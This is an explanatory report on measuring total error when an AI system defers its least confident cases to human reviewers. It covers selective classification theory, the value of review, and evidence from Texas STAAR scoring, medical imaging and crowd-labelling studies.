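# Total error when an AI system passes its hardest cases to human reviewers

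## What does it mean for an AI system to defer, and how is its error usually measured?

An AI system that defers decides some cases itself and passes the rest, unanswered, to a human reviewer, whose answer stands. Organisations have used deferral to digitise census forms, mark school tests and screen medical images. Researchers study it mainly as classification with a reject option, selective classification and selective prediction.

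The error rate that researchers usually report for such a system covers only the cases the model decides. It leaves out the reviewer's mistakes.

### Two answers on a Texas school test

Texas marks written answers this way on its state school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Since December 2023 a scoring engine has given every English-language answer a first score, and people have then marked some of them again. The engine's developers fitted it to answers that people had already marked. In spring 2024 it processed 9,690,388 answers from the reading and writing tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

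Two invented fourth-graders can illustrate the real scoring steps. One of them rewrites a clumsy sentence, a task worth one point. The engine computes a score of 1 and a confidence value, which estimates how likely that score is to match the final score from human marking. The developers built this estimate from held-back answers that had both an engine score and a human score. The agency expresses confidence as a percentile, and this answer is at the 60th, above the cut-off at the 10th. Nothing else about the answer looks unusual, so the pupil's report shows a 1 and no person reads the sentence.

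The other pupil's answer to a two-point question about a reading passage falls somewhere between one point and two. Low-confidence answers are often borderline ones like this, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The engine computes a 2, but its confidence value is at the 6th percentile, so the answer goes to a trained human scorer, who does not see the engine's score. She gives the answer a 1, and that is the score reported. A second scorer also reads a quarter of the short answers that reach a person, and an expert settles any disagreement.

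Besides the answers on which the engine has low confidence, the state sends human scorers about 10% of answers at random, as a check, and answers with odd features, such as many words that were not in the engine's training data. Blank answers get a zero with no human reading. People determined the score for 28.2% of answers in spring 2024. About 16% of all answers went to people because of low confidence. That is more than the cut-off alone would suggest, because the developers refitted the engine partway through and a low value from either version was enough to send an answer to a person.

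### Confidence, threshold and coverage

A *confidence score* is a number for each of the model's answers that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Texas uses a separate statistical model to produce it. In many systems, a classifier typically computes a probability for each possible answer, and the largest of these serves as the confidence. The *threshold* is the confidence below which the system defers. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a model that checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs and outputs "negative" with a confidence of 0.7. The system would defer if the threshold were 0.8 but keep the "negative" if it were 0.6.

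*Coverage* is the share of all cases that the model decides itself, a little under 72% in Texas. *Selective error* is the model's error rate on those cases alone. The formal definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Let f(x) be the model's answer on case x, and let g(x) be 1 if the system keeps the case and 0 if it defers. Let ℓ be the loss, which for plain right-or-wrong answers is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Then, with E for the average over all cases and Y for the correct answer:

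- coverage = E[g(X)]
- selective error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Because of the division in the second line, the deferred cases are excluded from both the total and the errors.

Moving the threshold changes both quantities, and a *risk-coverage curve* plots one against the other. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Sort the cases by confidence, raise the threshold step by step, and count again each time (the numbers are made up):

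| Threshold | Cases kept | Coverage | Errors on kept cases | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 80% | 50 | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 60% | 22 | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% |
| 0.98 | 200 | 20% | 2 | 1.0% |

Plotting the last column against the third gives the curve. An operator who can accept 4% error on the model's own decisions would pick a threshold of 0.90 and let the model decide 60% of cases.

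The curve slopes this way only because the model in the example is more often right when it is more confident. If confidence had no relation to the mistakes, deferring would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and selective error would stay near 10% at every coverage. Real confidence scores fall between these two cases, and they can work well on average but badly for a particular group. The Stanford AI Lab researchers tested five datasets and found that average accuracy rose reliably as coverage fell. On one of them, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst-served group fell. Their chest X-ray data shows how a model can be wrong with high confidence. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain. It then misses the fluid in untreated patients, the ones a hospital most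 needs to find. Deferring more cases did little to improve accuracy for these patients.

### From rejected characters to risk-coverage curves

The reject option is much older than present-day AI and began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory, where the machine could either name a character or reject it. Chow looked for the system with the lowest expected loss, given a loss for each kind of outcome, and alternatively for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the best rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

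The rule follows from giving a wrong answer a penalty of 1 and a rejection a fixed penalty t between 0 and 1. If the machine's best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, the average penalty for answering is 0.3 and the penalty for rejecting is t. The machine should therefore reject whenever the chance of error is above t. Lowering t slightly adds rejections of cases whose chance of error is almost exactly t, so at t = 0.2 every 100 extra rejections remove about 20 errors. Adding up these steps gives the error rate from the rejection rates at different values of t alone, without anyone checking the answers, provided the machine's probabilities are accurate.

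Because t is the same for every case, it works well when a clerk will retype each rejected character at a known wage. It works less well when a human reviewer is nearly always right on some cases and right only half the time on others.

Character readers later used the idea at scale. Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998) describes how scanners for the 2000 US census sorted handwritten entries into high-confidence and low-confidence results and a data entry worker checked the low-confidence ones. NIST, the US standards institute, compared digit-reading systems by plotting error rate against rejection rate. Each system gave every image a confidence between 0 and 1, and the testers rejected images in order of confidence, so they could plot the whole curve from a single file. The table above uses the same procedure.

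The current terms date from 2010, when El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification" and named the risk-coverage trade-off. They wanted a system that could be given an error limit, say 2%, and would answer as many cases as it could within that limit. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv presented a way to do this with deep neural networks, the family of models behind most current AI, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the method meets it with high probability. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats the same goal as a formal problem, in which the best strategy has the largest coverage possible while keeping selective error under the target.

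### What the curve leaves out

At the threshold of 0.80 in the table, the system keeps 800 cases, with 50 errors, and defers 200 cases on which the model would have made another 50. Deferral removes all 50 of those errors only if the reviewer gets all 200 cases right. If the reviewer makes 50 mistakes on them, the 1,000 people receive as many wrong decisions as they would have without deferral. The risk-coverage curve is the same whether the reviewer makes 50 mistakes or none.

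Chow's error rate divides the model's mistakes by all cases, which gives 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Selective error divides them by kept cases only, which gives 50 in 800, or 6.3%. Neither figure includes mistakes on the 200 deferred cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener observe that a system can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting everything. In a hospital that ran such a system, doctors would read every scan and make their usual mistakes. Team error includes those mistakes by adding the reviewer's errors on deferred cases to the model's errors on kept ones.

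Leaving deferred cases out of the error measure is harmless in some uses. Photo software that tags the people it recognises can leave doubtful faces untagged without anyone making a wrong decision about them. El-Yaniv and Wiener had such uses partly in mind when they wrote of applications that "can afford partial coverage". But in many of the standard examples, somebody must still decide the case. *Learning with Rejection* mentions further medical tests and calls that a spoken-dialogue system hands to a customer representative, and assigns them a cost. The Stanford AI Lab post goes further and describes abstentions in medicine as "easily handled by backing off to a doctor". Handing over an X-ray may well be easy, but the doctor can still misread it, and accuracy on kept cases and the rejection rate don't measure how often that happens. Yet these are the main metrics in the field's classic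 work, according to *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021).

In the Texas Education Agency's figures, two human scorers gave low-confidence short answers the same mark 78.9% of the time, averaged over 16 questions, and only 61% of the time on one fifth-grade question. If each answer has one right mark, at least one scorer is wrong whenever two disagree, so the scorers' average error rate on these answers must be at least half the disagreement rate, or about 10.5%. It could be higher, since two people can also agree on a wrong mark. The engine matched the final human mark on 72.5% of the same answers, which is some reason to prefer the people. But the agency's measure of the engine would not show how much better they are, because it treats the final human mark as correct and so counts every deferred answer as right.

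Schools have been less willing to assume this. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that they sent 64,489 reading tests back for rescoring in spring 2026, and that human scorers raised the marks on more than 13,300. People had given the original mark in 42% of those, so a later human reading changed roughly 5,600 human marks. That is enough to rule out a perfect reviewer, but these figures can't be used to calculate an error rate for either the engine or the scorers. Districts choose which tests to send, and reviewers can raise a mark but not lower it, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

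### Fewer errors, less work, or someone to answer for the decision

How much the omission matters depends on what the operator wants from deferral. One aim is fewer errors. The Texas Education Agency says it sends low-confidence answers to people so that unusual or borderline answers get fair and accurate scores. A more refined aim is to have people review the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, whatever the model's confidence. Texas now does some of this too. Under a rule introduced in 2025–26, a reading test's essay is automatically rescored if the test is within one point of the next performance level, as a school district explains in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026).

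Another aim is to reduce human work. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. An agency spokesman told KSAT that marking every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. An operator with this aim may be satisfied if errors stay the same. Bondi and colleagues choose the thresholds that make the combined system most accurate while capping the share of cases that people must review.

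The remaining aim is to have a person who is accountable for the decision. The same spokesman said the Texas system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring", which is close to this aim. The expectation is firmer in medicine. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* reports that US regulators have approved only a handful of machine-learning medical products for use without human supervision, all in low-risk settings, and expect clinicians to oversee the rest. A clinician can meet this expectation without improving accuracy. If she makes the same wrong diagnosis as the model would have, the patient has someone to hold responsible but gets no better treatment.

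The human work is fairly easy to estimate from the deferral rate and the time each case takes. The effect on errors is harder to establish. The rest of this report uses that effect as its main measure and also records the work saved.

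## How much error is left once the reviewer's mistakes are counted?

Team error is the sum of two parts, one from the model and one from the reviewer:

- team error = coverage × (model's error rate on kept cases) + deferral rate × (reviewer's error rate on deferred cases)

Suppose a model keeps 70% of a hospital's scans and misreads 4% of them, and doctors misread 15% of the other 30%. The model's errors affect 0.7 × 4%, or 2.8%, of all scans. The doctors' errors affect 0.3 × 15%, or 4.5%, so the team error is 7.3%. The risk-coverage curve for the same system shows an error of 4% at this coverage because it counts only the scans the model keeps.

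In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) added the algorithm's errors on the cases it handles to human errors on the rest, and used this sum to decide which cases to automate. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the algorithm's part of the sum "generalized risk", which is the same measure as Chow's error rate. They prefer it to selective error for comparing systems because it measures the chance that an incoming case ends in an undetected model mistake. It equals team error only if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

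### What the reviewer adds

If the system deferred nothing, the model would also answer the cases that now go to the reviewer. Its error rate would be:

- model alone = coverage × (model's error rate on kept cases) + deferral rate × (model's error rate on deferred cases)

Subtracting team error from this removes the kept cases, which the model answers either way, and leaves the gain from deferral:

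- gain = deferral rate × (model's error rate on deferred cases − reviewer's error rate on deferred cases)

The difference in brackets is the *value of review*. If the model would have misread 20% of the deferred scans, the value of review is 20 − 15 = 5 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 30% deferral rate gives a 1.5-point reduction in total error, from 8.8% for the model alone to 7.3% for the team.

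A perfect reviewer would have removed all of the model's errors on those scans, a gain of 0.3 × 20% = 6 points. Dividing the actual gain by the perfect reviewer's gain gives the share of it that the operator really gets:

- fraction realised = 1 − (reviewer's error rate on deferred cases ÷ model's error rate on deferred cases)

For the scans, this fraction is 1 − 15/20, or 25%. It doesn't depend on the deferral rate, so it can be just as low for a system that defers 5% of cases as for one that defers half. It is zero when the reviewer and the model are wrong equally often on the deferred cases, and negative when the reviewer is wrong more often.

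The Texas school tests allow a rough estimate. The scorers' error rate on low-confidence short answers was at least about 10.5%. The engine differed from the final human mark on 27.5% of answers. If its error rate was close to that, the scorers achieved no more than about 62% of the reduction in error that perfect reviewers would have achieved.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, prove the same relation between the overall gain and the value of review, and measure both on one synthetic and four real datasets. On a hate-speech dataset, the best of the seven deferral systems tested passed a tenth of the posts to people, whose accuracy on those posts was 29.5 percentage points higher than the model's. This raised accuracy over all posts by about 3 points, whereas sending every post to people would have raised it by only 1.9 points.

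### A worked example with 10,000 cases

The next example is invented, and it is less encouraging. A model decides 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. A reviewer working alone on the same cases would get 800 wrong. Sorting the cases by the model's confidence gives three bands:

| Band | Cases | Model's errors | Reviewer's errors | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 8,000 | 300 | 300 | 0 points |
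| Middle | 1,000 | 250 | 100 | 15 points |
| Least confident | 1,000 | 450 | 400 | 5 points |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 2 points |

Under *confidence-based deferral*, the reviewer gets the least confident band at 90% coverage, the least confident and middle bands at 80%, and every case at 0%. The next table compares selective error with team error calculated in three ways: with a perfect reviewer, with the reviewer's 8% average error rate applied to every kind of case, and with the reviewer's actual errors.

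| Coverage | Selective error | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong on 8% everywhere | True team error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 3.75% | 3% | 4.6% | 8% |
| 0% | undefined | 0% | 8% | 8% |

At 80% coverage, the model makes 300 errors on the 8,000 cases it keeps, which is a selective error of 3.75%. The reviewer makes another 400 + 100 = 500 errors on the 2,000 deferred cases. The total is 800 errors in 10,000 cases, or 8%.

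A perfect reviewer would have cut the error rate by 7 points, from 10% to 3%. The actual reviewer cuts it by 2 points, about 29% of the possible reduction, which matches the formula for the fraction realised (1 − 500/700). At 90% coverage the reviewer achieves a smaller fraction, half a point out of a possible 4.5.

An operator might try to correct for this by testing the reviewer on a random sample of cases. The test would give an error rate of about 8%, and the operator would forecast a team error of 4.6% at 80% coverage. That forecast is too low because the reviewer's error rate on the 2,000 deferred cases is 25%, three times the average. To forecast team error correctly, the operator needs to measure the reviewer on the deferred cases. The next section examines the evidence on whether real reviewers do so much worse on the cases that models find hard.

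Much of the older theory assumes that the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proved that under that assumption, training a model to reject cases at a fixed penalty is equivalent to minimising the team's loss. Chow's rule from 1970 uses such a penalty. With the penalty set at 8% here, the rule would value deferral at 45 − 8 = 37 points in the least confident band and 25 − 8 = 17 points in the middle band. The true values are 5 and 15, so the rule ranks the two bands in the wrong order.

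This order affects how many errors each hour of review removes. 1,000 reviews remove 50 errors in the least confident band and 150 in the middle band. Deferring only the middle band would lower team error to 8.5%, compared with 9.5% for deferring the same number of least confident cases. A confidence-based system cannot do this, because it reaches the middle band only after deferring everything below it. Systems that choose cases by the value of review can defer the middle band alone, and a later section covers how they learn to do so.

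An organisation that used to have people decide every case now gets the same 8% error rate with 2,000 reviews instead of 10,000. That is far less reviewing, but it doesn't help an organisation that wanted fewer errors than its reviewers already made.

### An average can also make the reviewer look useless

In the example, the reviewer is better than the model on average, and deferral still reduces error only a little. The reverse also happens. Raghu and colleagues compared a model with individual doctors at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar, in photographs of the back of the eye. As the correct answer, they used the grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussing each image. The doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of images and the model on about 4%.

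Although the doctors made more errors than the model on average, Raghu and colleagues found that they had a lower chance of error on about 5% of the images. The best split between model and doctors brought the error rate down to about 3.5%. More generally, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that if people make fewer errors than the model on some group of cases, there is a deferral rule with a lower team error than the model alone. The proof does not guarantee that anyone can find that rule.

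Part of the improvement in the eye study came from redistributing the doctors' time. When the model took over the easy images, the researchers assigned the freed doctors' grades to the remaining ones, so that several doctors could grade the same image. The reviewer's error rate on deferred cases therefore depends partly on how a hospital uses the time it saves. If it uses that time for second opinions, the error rate in the formula is that of two or three doctors together. Otherwise, it is that of a single doctor, which may well be higher.

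### When to stop deferring

Raising the threshold slightly moves a small share of cases from the model to the reviewer and leaves the rest where they were. Team error falls by that share times the value of review for those cases. The team should therefore defer more cases only while the value of review at the threshold is positive.

The value of review at the threshold can differ a lot from its average over all deferred cases. Suppose the operator in the example also defers the 1,000 cases on which the model is least confident among the remaining 8,000, and the reviewer makes 90 errors on them where the model would have made 60. Selective error improves again, from 3.75% to 3.4%, but team error rises from 8% to 8.3%. The average value of review over all 3,000 deferred cases is still positive, at 5.7 points, because the reviewer made fewer errors on the first 2,000 than the model would have.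 An operator who checked only that reviewers beat the model on deferred cases overall would wrongly conclude that the extra deferral had helped.

The rule held in Palomba and colleagues' synthetic data, where they estimated how much more often the human was right than the model on cases at the threshold. At 20% coverage, the human was right about 36 percentage points less often, so the system was deferring too much. At 60% coverage, the human was right about 49 points more often, so it was deferring too little. Between 40% and 50%, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the combined accuracy of the human and model peaked in the same range. On the real datasets, many of the estimates were too noisy to distinguish from zero, which Palomba and colleagues attributed to small test sets and small differences between human and model near the threshold.

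The rule may not work when the system ranks cases by confidence, because the value of review need not fall steadily as the threshold rises. In the worked example, it rises from 5 points to 15 and then falls to 0. If the reviewer had made 500 errors in the least confident band instead of 400, the first step would have raised team error by half a point, but the second would still have lowered it by 1.5. An operator who stopped when error first rose would have missed the better setting. It is safer to compute team error at every threshold and pick the one with the lowest error.

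Ranking cases by how much review is expected to reduce the loss avoids the problem. Okati and colleagues show that, for any fixed model and with no limit on reviewing, the best rule defers exactly those cases where the model's expected loss is higher than the reviewer's. If people can take only a limited share of cases, the cut-off for the expected reduction may have to be above zero, so that only the most valuable reviews go ahead. In practice, nobody knows the expected losses for individual cases, so a system has to estimate them.

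An operator who pays for reviews should also stop earlier. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) includes an optional charge for each deferral in addition to the reviewer's errors. If a review costs $2, avoiding an error costs $40 in the least confident band (20 reviews per error) and about $13 in the middle band (6.7 reviews). An operator willing to pay $30 per avoided error should not defer the least confident band alone, but could defer both bands, which costs $20 per avoided error.

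### When deferral adds errors

Team error rises whenever the reviewer is worse than the model on the cases that the system passes on. Madras and colleagues illustrate this with a model that screens for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is unsure about the rare kind without pigment. If the doctor who reviews its uncertain cases is even less accurate on this kind, they point out, the model should answer despite its doubts.

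That example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured real ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people correctly answered 28.4% of the questions on which an AI model was least confident, while the model correctly answered 37.7%. Deferring those questions would have added about nine errors per hundred deferred questions. On a dataset of galaxy images, Palomba and colleagues found that people did worse than the model on the deferred cases at every coverage below 70%. At 80% and 90% coverage, people seemed to do slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

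Too much deferral can also undo a gain from a little. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small language model answered 1,218 test prompts and got 7.3% wrong. The "reviewer" was a second language model, Gemma 4 31B-it:

| Share deferred | Team error |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 12.3% |

The small model's own curve does not show the rise. Its selective error is 2.6% at 80% coverage, and its most confident 35% of answers contain no errors. It made only 25 errors on the larger set it kept at 80% coverage, so with half the prompts deferred, it can have made at most 25 of the team's roughly 150 errors. Gemma must have made the other 125 or more. The small model would have made at most 89 errors on the deferred half if it had answered those prompts itself. These error rates don't measure how people would perform, but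 the arithmetic would be the same with a human reviewer.

### Corrections and new mistakes

The value of review is a net figure. On some deferred cases the reviewer corrects an error the model would have made, and on others the reviewer gets wrong what the model would have got right. Cases that both get right or both get wrong make no difference. So:

- value of review = (share of cases where only the model is wrong) − (share of cases where only the reviewer is wrong)

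Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked paid raters and AI models 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether a model is being deceptive or a plan of action is unsafe. Groups of three unassisted raters, answering by vote, got 62.5% right, and the AI model Sonnet got 65.3%. Only the model was wrong on 12.7% of questions, a share the paper calls the opportunity, and only the raters were wrong on 15.5%, which it calls the risk. The value of review over all questions was therefore −2.8 points, meaning that handing every question to the raters would have raised the error rate from 34.7% to 37.5%.

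The 12.7% is still a large potential gain. A selector that always took the right answer when either the human or the model had it would have cut the error rate to 22%. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the two answers, most of them based on confidence, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they used the rule that did best on the test data for each combination, which biases the result upward, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two working alone. They deliberately chose tasks that both people and models find hard, so the exact shares would not carry over to an ordinary workload.

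In the least confident band of the worked example, the drop from 450 errors to 400 could mean that reviewers made 50 corrections and no new mistakes, or 250 corrections and 200 new mistakes. Team error is 9.5% either way. But in the second case, 200 people get a wrong decision that the model would have got right, and a better rule for choosing which of the band's cases go to reviewers could remove up to 250 errors instead of 50.

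The net figure can also differ between groups of people. On a set of chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral at 80% coverage raised accuracy on male patients' deferred scans by up to 26 points. For female patients, the gains were smaller and not statistically different from zero. A hospital that measured only overall team error would have seen an improvement without learning that it was mostly among male patients.

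### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

All the formulas so far count every mistake equally. Yet missing a tumour is usually much worse than recalling a healthy patient for another scan. To allow for this, let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed harm cost k. Each side's error rate then becomes an average cost per case:

- cost per case = k × (share of cases that are missed harms) + (share of cases that are false alarms)

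Replacing the error rates with these costs gives team cost. The value of review is then the model's cost minus the reviewer's, and the stopping rule stays the same.

Weighting missed harms more heavily than false alarms can reverse the decision to defer. Suppose that in the least confident band of the worked example, the model's 450 errors are 150 missed harms and 300 false alarms, while the reviewer's 400 are 250 missed harms and 150 false alarms. If all errors count equally, deferral removes 50 of them. If a missed harm counts five times as much as a false alarm (k = 5), the weighted total is 5 × 150 + 300 = 1,050 for the model and 5 × 250 + 150 = 1,400 for the reviewer, so deferral increases the weighted error. The two totals are equal at k = 1.5, because the reviewer makes 150 fewer false alarms but misses 100 more harms.

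It can also be worth deferring to a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the model. Suppose a cautious reviewer makes 500 errors on the same cases, of which 50 are misses and 450 are false alarms. At k = 5, her weighted error is 5 × 50 + 450 = 700, which is low enough to make deferring to her worthwhile.

Counting a missed harm as five times as bad as a false alarm also changes which cases the model should treat as doubtful. If the model puts the probability of harm at p, raising the alarm has an expected loss of 1 − p, and staying silent has an expected loss of 5p. Raising the alarm is better whenever p is above 1/6. The better choice has its highest expected loss at p = 1/6, where both choices have an expected loss of 0.83. At p = 0.5, where an ordinary confidence score is lowest, raising the alarm has an expected loss of only 0.5. A system that defers the cases closest to 50% would therefore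 pass on the wrong ones, unless the reviewer is especially good at them.

Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, apply this approach to fraud detection, where blocking an honest customer and letting a fraud through have different costs. Their method estimates each analyst's chance of error and assigns cases to minimise total cost. They report that it cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The analysts were simulated, so this result shows that the method can work when reviewers behave as modelled. For reviewing AI-written answers, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also weight each answer's chance of being wrong by the harm the error would do, how easily a reviewer could fix it and how long the review would take.

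Some organisations may instead object more to a machine's mistake than to a person's, whatever kind of mistake it is. Raghu and colleagues represent this by multiplying the model's errors by a factor λ. A large λ can raise the model's average weighted error above the doctors', but it doesn't rule the model out for every image. In the eye photographs, they could pick out a group, 44% of the total, on which the model made no errors, so its weighted error there is zero for any λ.

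## Do people find the same cases hard as models do?

In the worked example above, the reviewer got 8% of all cases wrong but 25% of the deferred ones, which is why deferral removed so few errors. Real reviewers also tend to do worse on cases that are hard for a model. Their accuracy drops by a few percentage points on some tasks and falls almost to chance on others. Much of this variation depends on why the cases are hard.

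### Why a case is hard

Some inputs don't contain the answer, so people can't find it any better than models can. For example, a wildlife camera with a motion sensor may take its picture just after the animal has left. Passing such a case to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can get information the model didn't have, such as the previous frame, a second X-ray view or a conversation with the patient. Other inputs have no agreed answer, such as a joke that half its readers find offensive. A moderator can decide whether the joke stays up, but there may be no fact that makes her decision right or wrong.

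Passing a case to a person helps most when the case has an answer that the model lacks the training or context to find. Online moderation seems to have many such cases. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million actions by human and automated moderators in 24 Reddit communities. About 13.5% of the actions were in disputed cases, where different moderators made opposite decisions. In 93% of the disputed cases where a bot acted first and a person last, the bot removed the comment and a person then restored it. Some of these bots match words against a list, and a person who knows the community can tell when a listed word is harmless. This doesn't prove that the person was right, though, because Alipour and colleagues treat the last decision as correct.

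A reviewer may also lack the expertise that a case needs. In the Reddit logs, human moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had on average 51 more days of experience than the moderator they reversed. Whether deferring a difficult case adds or removes an error may depend on whether it goes to a novice or a specialist.

Finally, a task can be too hard for both the model and the reviewer. On 22% of Shi and colleagues' questions about overseeing AI systems, the three raters' vote and the model Sonnet were both wrong. Faulty reference answers may explain some of these cases. On the others, passing the question to the raters replaces one wrong answer with another, and the error will fall only if the raters get better evidence or tools.

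A model may be 60% confident in its answer because a photograph is blurred or because it shows a species that was rare in the training data, and the score is the same either way. More training would remove the uncertainty about the rare species, which researchers call epistemic, but not the uncertainty from the blur, which they call aleatoric. Confidence-based deferral sends both photographs to the reviewer, who may recognise the rare animal at once but do no better than the model on the blurred photograph.

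### The camera-trap experiment

Bondi and colleagues measured how well people do on deferred cases, using photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label pictures from motion-triggered cameras on an African savanna. People had to say whether a photograph contained an animal. About seven in ten of the project's pictures contain none, because heat or wind set off the camera. In many of the others, the animal is camouflaged, partly out of the frame or tiny in the distance.

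The system gave each image a score for how likely it was to contain an animal. The researchers searched for the range of scores in which deferring to the volunteers' past labels would raise accuracy most, and chose one that covered about 1% of images. The system deferred 1,297 of roughly 150,000 test images. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

The past labels suggested that review would help a lot. Individual volunteers had agreed with the volunteers' consensus, which served as the correct answer, on about 96% of images. If reviewers had been as accurate on the deferred images, they would have removed about nine in ten of the model's errors there.

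Bondi and colleagues then recruited 198 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, gave them a short training and showed them 80 of the deferred images. They picked the images so that the model was right on exactly half, and so that half contained animals. Each participant saw 20 images under each of four conditions, which differed in the message that came with the image:

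| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

In the two conditions without the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right and on 50.5% of those it got wrong. (Both figures are calculated from averages in the paper.) Guessing would score 50%, so participants did about as well as guessing on the images where the model needed correcting.

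The fall from 96% to 58.4% can't all be attributed to shared difficulty, because the 96% belongs to Serengeti volunteers, while the participants were paid newcomers. Two experts on the Serengeti data also took the survey, but two people are too few to show how much experience would reduce the fall. The choice of images also had a small effect. The model was wrong on half of the 80 images but on only 42.3% of the images the system actually deferred. Reweighting the participants' results to match the deferred images gives an accuracy of about 59.6%, so this difference explains only about one percentage point of the fall.

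The reweighting makes a bigger difference to the comparison with the model. On the 80 images, participants with no message seem to beat the model by 8.4 points, because the researchers fixed the model's accuracy at 50%. On the real mix, the model scores 57.7% and the value of review shrinks to about 2 points. By the formula in the last section, these reviewers would have reduced error by about 5% as much as perfect reviewers.

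Some of the "correct" answers may also be wrong. The cameras often took three pictures in a row, and volunteers gave all three the same label, so a picture can be labeled "animal" even though the animal has already left the frame. Bondi and colleagues found 3 such mistakes in a random sample of 400 images. That is 0.75% of the sample, but the model's overall error rate was only about 2.6%. If a model and a person both correctly call one of these pictures empty, both are marked wrong, which makes their errors look more alike than they are.

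The gap between 66.3% and 50.5% is better evidence of shared difficulty than the fall from 96%, because the same people produced both figures in the same session, so differences between volunteers and newcomers can't explain the gap.

Telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder on images they expected to be difficult, but didn't record how long participants took. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy across the conditions from 60.2% to 57.8%. When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on images the model got right and fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on images it got wrong.

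People and the model tended to find the same images hard, which helps explain why showing participants the model's prediction did more harm than good. Most participants already agreed with the model on the images it got right, so the prediction could correct few of them. More participants disagreed with it on the images it got wrong, so the prediction could lead more of them to abandon a right answer. They also followed the prediction more often when they were unsure. The experiment therefore supports withholding the model's answer from the reviewer, as Texas does with its scoring engine. Bondi and colleagues warn that the messages may well have different effects on other tasks and on experts. A later section covers how clinicians react when an AI system abstains.

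### When people do well where the model is unsure

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found much less overlap. The study used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Three sets of labels from crowd workers were each about 82% accurate, and thirteen models trained on such labels were between 84.5% and 90% accurate.

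Liu and colleagues grouped the images by model confidence and fitted straight lines to the accuracy of the models and the workers across the groups. For every 10-point drop in confidence, the models' accuracy fell by 10 points (a slope of 1.00) and the workers' by only about one point (a slope of 0.11). Although the workers were less accurate than every model overall, they were more accurate on the images where the models had low confidence. Replacing a model's low-confidence answers with one worker's labels raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the model. Replacing them with answers from the best second model for the purpose raised it by only 1.1 to 2.4 points.

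The slope matters because it determines the value of review. Suppose a model's confidence c equals its chance of being right, and the reviewer's accuracy at that confidence is a + bc. Then:

- value of review = a − (1 − b) × c

If b is 0, the reviewer is equally accurate at every confidence level, and the value of review rises by one point for each point that the model's confidence falls. If b is 1, the reviewer's accuracy falls as fast as the model's, and deferring low-confidence cases is no more useful than deferring any others. The next table shows cases where the model's confidence is 60%, for a reviewer and a model that are both right 90% of the time on average. All the numbers except the slope of 0.11 are invented.

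| Slope b | Reviewer's accuracy on these cases | Value of review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30 points |
| 0.11 | 86.7% | 26.7 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15 points |
| 1 | 60% | 0 points |

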